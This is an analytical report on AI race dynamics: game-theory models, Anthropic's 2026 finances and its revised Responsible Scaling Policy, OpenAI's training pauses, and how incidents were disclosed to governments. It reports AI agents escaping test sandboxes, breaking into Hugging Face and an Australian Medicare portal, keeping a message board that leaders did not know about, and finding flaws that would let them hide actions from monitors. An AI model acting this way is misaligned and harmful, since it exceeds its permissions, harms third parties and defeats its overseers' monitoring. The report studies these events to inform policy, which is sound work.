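When *c* is 15, the dilemma can end in several ways. If the winner shares enough of the benefits to raise *B* to 50, a government that accelerates alone gains only 12.5, which is less than 15. If accelerating helps less than expected and *x* is 35%, it gains only 12. The dilemma also ends if both governments, not just one, believe the danger is greater.

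The right-hand column of the table shows a weakness of the model. Once the rival accelerates, joining in is worth 20 more than holding back, however large *c* is, because the model subtracts the same *c* from each country's payoff whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions worth changing. If two hurried projects together reduced each country's payoff by 40 instead of 15, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 20 by joining in and 25 by holding back, so it would prefer to hold back.

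#### Why repetition can help

In a second version, AGI arrives with a fixed probability each round, and until then both countries earn ordinary income from AI. Each can now threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If ordinary income is the same at either pace, Abraham and colleagues' condition implies that cooperation is stable when *c* is larger than the gain from cheating, 20, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives during the round in which a country cheats.

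How quickly each side can catch the other cheating therefore matters a great deal, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in any year and inspectors report annually, the temptation is worth 8. If they report monthly, the chance per round is about 4% and the temptation is worth 0.8. A danger of 5 would be too small to sustain the agreement with annual reports but more than enough with monthly ones.

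#### Why repetition can hurt

Root also starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but in his model the states can damage each other's progress. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet in equilibrium both states choose sabotage.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Each state's economy would grow by 10 without sabotage. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 4, so a state that cared only about its own growth would never do it. But suppose each state also counts half of any lead over the other as a gain, and half of any deficit as a loss. Sabotaging a peaceful rival is then worth 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, more than the 10 from peace. The victim is left with 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and can raise that to 5 by sabotaging back. Both states end up with 5, half of what they would have had in peace.

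Repeating the game makes competition worse in Root's model but can make cooperation possible in Abraham and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that sabotage does lasting damage. A state that waits until the next round to retaliate may be weaker by then, so the threat of retaliation deters less. Abraham and colleagues note that repetition fails if both sides know which round is the last, because neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, and cooperation in earlier rounds then breaks down too.

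Root finds that competition also worsens when an AGI breakthrough produces "wonder weapons" and when states have the option of a pre-emptive strike, because a state that fears an attack then has a reason to attack first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. Both RAND papers predict restraint only if the states take a common danger seriously.

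Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to prevent a race with the threat of sabotage. In their proposal, which they compare to nuclear deterrence, states don't make aggressive bids for sole dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The disagreement depends partly on whether sabotage can remain only a threat, and in Root's single-round model both states carry it out.

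### The Manhattan Trap

Abraham and colleagues treat the size of the prize and the size of the danger as separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two are linked for superintelligence, because whatever makes the prize large enough to race for also makes the race dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept the racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival.

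The first consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It could also steal the research, which would erase the American lead, but security tight enough to prevent theft would give China a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid war. China might fail to notice what superintelligence means, but in that case there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but its need for buildings and electricity makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

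The second is loss of control. Few things would be more dangerous to lose control of than a system that can overpower every military on Earth. Such a system would probably also have to improve extremely quickly to get that far ahead of every other AI system, leaving little time to develop methods for controlling it.

The third danger arises even if people keep control of the AI. Whoever commands such a system, whether a company, a project leader or a few officials, has the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The race could therefore end liberal democracy at home, even if its purpose was to protect democracy from China.

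These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table swaps the last two numbers, but that would make restraint better whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text. With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Verification could then be far from perfect and still make restraint worthwhile, though the 11% depends entirely on the assumed gap between 10 and 1.

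#### The case for an American lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Advocates of racing think that an agreement with China is unlikely and that a comfortable lead would leave time to work on safety.

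Katzke and Futerman themselves give the strongest numerical version of this case. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that puts national survival first will build it, even if it regrets the 10% risk.

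An agreement would change this choice only if it brought the 20% risk of stopping below 10%. The choice would also change if building superintelligence carried a further 15% chance of provoking a catastrophic war, because the total risk of building would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is higher than the risk of stopping. So the two sides could share the same values and disagree only about how well inspections work and how China would react.

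Supporters of an American lead can also stop assuming that the winner would gain total dominance. If being first brought lasting economic and conventional military advantages but left nuclear deterrence intact, the United States would still have something to win, and China would have less reason to risk a war. I think this is the most serious objection to the Manhattan Trap, which applies only to people who expect total dominance. Katzke and Futerman answer that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep pace and being first matters less. This may well be right, but it is a forecast about how fast the technology spreads and doesn't follow from the racers' own assumptions.

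*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) adds arguments for both sides. James Fearon contends that AGI will not make it safe to launch a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, which weakens both the case for racing and the fear of a pre-emptive war. Karl Mueller argues that a government may still attack if it wrongly believes that its rival is about to gain the ability to strike safely. Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger and sees companies already cutting corners. Kreps's proposal requires states to be open with each other while racing hard, and the simulations give little reason to expect that.

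### How company profit can change a state's choice

Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow their country's priorities, and leave modeling private firms as separate players to future work. Company revenue could still fit in their model as part of the ordinary income each country collects before AGI arrives.

This income can decide whether countries cooperate. Suppose *c* is 25, so that staying at baseline beats accelerating alone by 5, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. The countries will collect ordinary income for nine rounds on average. If accelerating earns 0.6 more per round, the extra income adds up to 5.4, which outweighs the 5. This assumes that each country fixes its pace at the start; the threat of retaliation would make cooperation sturdier. If careful systems sell better, the same arithmetic favours restraint. The model therefore links commercial income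 to a state's choice, but it takes the country's income as given and doesn't model companies deciding to pursue it.

The model extends easily to taxes on the winner's profits, though Abraham and colleagues don't single them out. Suppose the danger *c* is 22 and winning is worth 100, so that accelerating alone gains 20 and both countries can stay at baseline. If the winning country's companies then earn an extra 40 and pay a quarter of it in tax, winning is worth 110, accelerating alone gains 22.5, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

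*AI Sovereignty* (2026) offers a qualitative model of military capability, setting out causes and effects without estimating their size. It assumes that national power in AI depends on a country's total computing capability, and links this to measures below the national level that a government can try to influence. Each country can build up its own capability or degrade its rival's. The model describes how a healthy AI industry might become a military asset, but a government can't use it to work out how much extra risk that asset is worth.

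Unlike taxes, lobbying can change a government's beliefs about the race without changing the race itself. With *c* at 25 and the original payoffs, restraint is stable. If a company persuades its government that winning is worth 130 instead of 100, the apparent gain from accelerating rises to 27.5, and the government races even though winning is still worth 100. Abraham and colleagues' model can't represent this, because both countries in it have the same accurate beliefs.

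The evidence for lobbying comes from documents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American companies asking for relief from regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and connecting those requests to rivalry with other countries. Rendall and colleagues observe that the idea that a race is already underway has taken hold in the United States. Neither work measures how much company pressure changed any government's decision, so the link between lobbying and policy is plausible but not yet established.

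### How state support can raise a company's prize

Economists have also modelled some of the ways governments affect companies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calculates how a subsidy changes the profits of competing developers and of the business that deploys their models. Jensen and others (2023), also cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, study the price of computing power and subsidies for safety.

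In Han and colleagues' model, the form of government support matters as much as the amount. In the earlier example of a race of 100,000 rounds with a prize of 10,000, both companies work safely. If a government promises the winner a contract worth 990,000, the prize rises to 1,000,000 and unsafe work becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If it spends the same money on annual grants for companies that pass inspections, safe work becomes more attractive than before. Han and colleagues didn't study government contracts, and no state chooses the prize in their model, but this calculation uses only their formulas.

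Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, want governments to use this kind of leverage. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments might pay a premium for compliant systems, supply resources to help them comply, and shut outsiders out of lucrative markets. The profit motive would then help limit the race, though how many companies would join is still a guess.

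State and company incentives can also conflict. Suppose two governments face the payoffs in which *c* is 25, so each will stay at baseline only if it is at least 80% sure the other country will. The American government is 95% sure that the Chinese government intends to keep its word, but it also thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese company will secretly accelerate anyway to win its own prize. It therefore puts the chance that China as a whole holds back at 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. This is below the 80% threshold, so the American government races. Neither government wanted to race, and inspections of state projects alone would not have reassured either of them.

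## Revenue, safety pledges and pauses at AI companies in 2026

In the mathematical models, a theorist chooses the value of the prize and works out whether careful development is still worthwhile. Real companies rarely publish the figures needed for that calculation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published many of these figures in October 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. In February, it had dropped a promise to pause dangerous development. Its competitor OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn. If profit speeds up the race, it should have affected these decisions.

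### What a delay could cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and the company took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures below come from its prospectus, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The January to March figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

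| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| **2025** | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| **January–March 2026** | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| **April–June 2026** | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| **July–September 2026** | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than the "run rates" often quoted in the press, which scale up a short period of sales to a full year. Anthropic left its own run rate blank in the October filing. The most quoted number is a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, which Nolan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. This loss is a poor measure of commercial pressure because about $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge, mostly from a rise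 in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

A one-month halt in training might cost Anthropic about $3 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2026 alone. This rough estimate assumes that the halt would delay all the company's later growth by a month and that revenue would keep growing by 47% a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters. Anthropic would then earn about $21.9 billion in the last quarter, instead of $24.9 billion without the halt.

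The true figure could be much lower, because a company that stops training new models can still sell its existing ones and use the freed chips to serve customers. Growth had also slowed, from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and they can presumably switch to a competitor with a better model from one month to the next.

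#### Bills that arrive during a pause

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Pausing would save the company little because, according to Daily Sabah, many of its agreements with suppliers are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

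If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would collect about $68 billion. That is slightly less than the commitments due in that time, and it would also have to pay its staff. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* estimates that the share sale brought in another $79.4 billion. Anthropic could therefore survive a year without growth, and perhaps two, but not many, because more than $800 billion of its commitments fall due later. The pressure to grow comes less from bills due within a year than from contracts that make sense only if revenue keeps rising for years.

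#### What shareholders can do about a pause

Investors who dislike a pause can't vote out Anthropic's leaders. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance investors' returns against a public purpose.

Investors can still pay less for Anthropic's shares or refuse to buy more. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might need more money "sooner than expected". Its employees also own shares, so a fall in the price would affect the people who decide how fast to work.

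Competitors were also raising money, so a company that paused alone would face well-funded rivals. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, raised $85.7 billion in June, and Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

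Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, when the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the original until the required security was in place.

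Anthropic included an exception to the promise in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

#### The condition about a lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ties the company's commitments to delay to what other developers are doing. Competitors, previously addressed in a footnote, are now central to the policy. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

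| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model** | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk** | Delay until its own precautions match theirs |
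| **Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people who study AI races. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case.

Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to show that a new model is safe. Under the first row of the table, it waits until its lead is no longer significant, perhaps after four or five months, and may then proceed before the safety work is finished. This resembles the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, who takes as many precautions as the lead allows.

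The rule could also fail if everyone adopted it. If two companies had equally capable models and neither could show that its own was safe, both would carry on, because neither would have a lead or evidence that the other had contained the risk. If both had already contained it, the rule would make each keep its precautions up to the other's standard. In the trust dilemma, the rule therefore helps companies stay careful if they start that way, but it gives companies already in a race no way out.

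Information matters here as much as profit. Anthropic's first commitment applies only if it has "clear evidence" about its competitors, and the second only if it has "strong evidence". Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. A rival that hides its progress can therefore release Anthropic from a commitment to wait, even if that rival is a year behind.

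#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

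Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might not be able to build some of the protections that future models would need on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

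The collective-action argument is sound if rivals will race regardless of what Anthropic does. But Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If competitors copied the strict version, they might also copy the looser one, a risk the argument leaves out.

In its post, Anthropic does not list revenue among its reasons, though it mentions that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The post can't establish whether money played a part, because a company could have written the same policy either to protect its sales or out of fear of reckless rivals. The timing fits both explanations, since a pause was becoming much more expensive in early 2026 and Anthropic was also approaching the capability levels at which it expected the old rules to become unworkable.

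#### The critics and a defence

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic is giving up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to a silent one, or to a change made just before a release.

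*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The author accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to the policy, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the LessWrong copy recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

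This criticism seems fair even if the new policy is wiser. A promise to pause is supposed to reassure competitors and the public that the company will pause even when pausing becomes expensive. If the company can withdraw it before then, the promise gives rivals little reason to slow down.

The new version adds some outside pressure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain the comparison. When that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report on highly capable models if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. These rules make a decision to continue easier to criticise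 but don't prevent it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August without knowing that its competitors would do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown. The company's AI agents had been involved in a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

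The slowdown had several parts:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.
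- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run had not resumed when OpenAI published its account on 18 August.
- Many other Astra workloads also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work went first.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company therefore kept earning money from its existing models while it delayed the next ones.

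OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar amount. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. That is a real sacrifice for a company short of chips, and it lasts longer than a two-week pause.

OpenAI also made some future pauses routine. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. Employees following this rule don't have to persuade an executive that safety is worth a delay, so commercial pressure has less opportunity to affect the decision, though it could still affect how sensitive the alarm is.

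#### The September pause

The second, broader pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, judging by its later announcement, also stopped using them internally.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

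Outsiders cannot easily tell whether 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.

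The two pauses totaled 25 days. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with three American companies a month apart, a company that made no progress for 25 days would lose most of its lead. OpenAI lost less than that because much of its work continued in August, but it still accepted delays in a competitive market. This is evidence against a strong version of the profit mechanism, in which competition makes any slowdown impossible.

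OpenAI's pause in training is weaker evidence that a company would give up a product that was already selling. Some teams in Intelligence Rising also paused training, but none delayed deployment over safety. If a company withdrew its most profitable model because of a danger nobody outside the company had noticed, that would be much harder to reconcile with the profit mechanism.

### Amodei's call for a slower industry

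On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the global industry to slow down. He argued that using even an extra year or two for alignment before models reach critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

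A call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of the caller's motives. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to a race, so even a company that cares only about profit may sincerely ask for restraint. A leading company may also hope that a general slowdown will preserve its position. Amodei's request is consistent with Anthropic's policy, under which the company will wait if its competitors are careful but does not promise to wait alone in a close race.

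He went further in a message on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised to pace the training and deployment of the company's systems for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted by Hindustan Times.

The quoted pledge has no exception for competitors, but Anthropic's policy does. If a rival were about to release a model as capable as Anthropic's, the company could continue without breaking the February policy, even though its chief executive had publicly said it would wait. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic could resolve the conflict by removing the exception.

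Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though its chief executive had asked for the industry to slow down. The company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share and charged $83. The first trade was at $111.50, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. The base offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have agreed with the chief executive, or they may have assumed that a general slowdown wouldn't happen. They had not yet seen how a long pause would affect revenue, which had just grown by 47% in a quarter.

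Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models more capable faster than it could develop safeguards for them. This could happen even if the company never released another product. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

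People who believe AI will do great good have a reason to hurry even without profit. In his listing-day message, Amodei recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable, and said AI could speed up medical progress. To someone with this view, every month of delay may lead to more deaths. Studying a developer with the same beliefs but no sales would help separate this motive from profit. If that developer hurried just as much, profit would be a poor explanation for the haste.

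A company's motive for pausing should affect when it resumes. A company worried mainly about security should resume once it has tested the repairs, whatever its competitors are doing, while one worried mainly about sales should become impatient when a rival releases a better model. OpenAI's account fits the security explanation fairly well, since the company resumed work case by case and restarted training in October after searching for flaws. However, OpenAI itself designed the test, judged the result and wrote the account.

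OpenAI also denied that it was only reacting to a scandal. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company presented the August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of urgency and of preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI. The company used more computing power to understand how its systems reason, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that it shifted resources towards safety. It paid for permanent monitoring as well, which a pause announced only for appearances would not have required.

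#### When caution is profitable

The risk of lawsuits and lost customers can make a pause profitable. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales and removes a 5% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The pause prevents an average loss of $2.5 billion, which is more than it costs. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, pausing is also the profitable choice. If it would pay for only a fifth, the pause saves it $0.5 billion on average, so a company that cares only about profit would not pause.

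Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models escaped the systems meant to contain them. Such incidents can lead to claims from victims and can worry business customers. The September incident seems to have done less damage than the one in July, yet it led to a broader pause. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI responds only to harm it might have to pay for, although a second escape so soon after the first might have been especially embarrassing.

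Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company is worth. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares then outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion. Shareholders could lose all of that, but an accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did just enough to bankrupt the company. Insurance may not cover the rest of the damage either. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports the company's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The profit motive can therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents while giving them too little reason to prevent the worst ones.

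Courts may clarify how much of the cost of AI harms developers must pay. A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If the companies became more cautious after losing such a case, while their technology and rivals stayed the same, that would be good evidence that money had been influencing how careful they were.

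Anthropic's risk reports could provide more direct evidence. If the company cites competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead with a dangerous model, it must explain how the comparison affected its assessment. Readers could then check whether its standards loosened as rivals caught up. But the policy doesn't require it to publish how much it would have lost in sales by delaying, which outsiders would need to know to test for commercial pressure.

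## What companies told governments: AI incidents, disclosure rules and claims about China

Outsiders depend on AI companies for facts about both danger and money. If restricted information lets developers set the pace, there should be dangerous events that a company knew about and the responsible governments did not. Four incidents from 2026 have enough known dates to check this. In three of them, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers during a developer's internal tests. Two of these cases involved OpenAI's agents and one involved Anthropic's. The fourth incident happened at Google in May.

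### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reviews emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, and who learned of it |
|---|---|
| **April** | Anthropic's models begin breaking into outside organisations during tests |
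| **May** | The incident at Google takes place |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| **18 June** | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, and nobody notices |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm, and staff let the test continue |
| **5–8 July** | OpenAI responds to an outage that its agents caused, then resumes testing |
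| **11–13 July** | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| **19–21 July** | OpenAI discovers its role, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public |
| **30 July** | Anthropic discloses its models' break-ins |
| **12 August, at the latest** | OpenAI records the Medicare incident internally |
| **26 August** | OpenAI publishes its full report on the Hugging Face attack |
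| **10 September** | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the Medicare portal |
| **19 September** | The Australian prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| **Late September** | The prime minister tells the public |
| **September** | Google confirms its May incident after a press report |

### Late discovery: the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

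OpenAI's own team saw agents reaching the internet almost eight weeks before the alert that led to the discovery. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

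In June, the people at OpenAI who could have called a regulator didn't understand what their colleagues had seen, so the case differs somewhat from the usual suspicion that a developer understands a danger and keeps quiet about it. A company in a hurry may be more likely to let a test continue after an alarm, but staff who misjudged the alarm would do the same, and there isn't enough information in the published timeline to tell these explanations apart.

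The details came out over five weeks. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. It first described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. The public learned about the missed warnings three weeks later, and Axios led with them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

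OpenAI also asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but neither of the earlier alarms, so the public largely has to rely on OpenAI's account of how it handled them.

### Late disclosure: the Medicare portal

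OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agent reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records.

The slow discovery has an innocent explanation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching through billions of past test and training runs, where it found the break-in. It attributed the remaining delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had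 only part of the story. Checking the facts is a good reason to wait a few days but a weak reason to wait a month, since Services Australia could have searched its own records while OpenAI investigated.

OpenAI may also have been slower to report the Australian break-in because nobody else knew about it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might have stayed hidden if OpenAI hadn't written. Hugging Face had already gone public about the attack on it, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting in that case. Two cases can't establish a motive, and the attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious, but the dates are consistent with companies reporting faster when somebody else is likely to disclose the incident.

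On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six cases that didn't include the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Announcing a flaw before anyone has repaired it would help attackers, so there is good reason to keep it from the public for a while, but not from the website's owner.

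The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and rated the incident's impact "low", and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly unless both sides agreed. For part of September, the company and the government knew about the incident without the public knowing. Players in RAND's exercises had debated much the same choice about whether to tell the public.

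### Anthropic, Google and the cost of looking

Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. The public therefore heard up to about three and a half months after the first test went wrong. Some of that delay may be because Anthropic did not notice the problem immediately.

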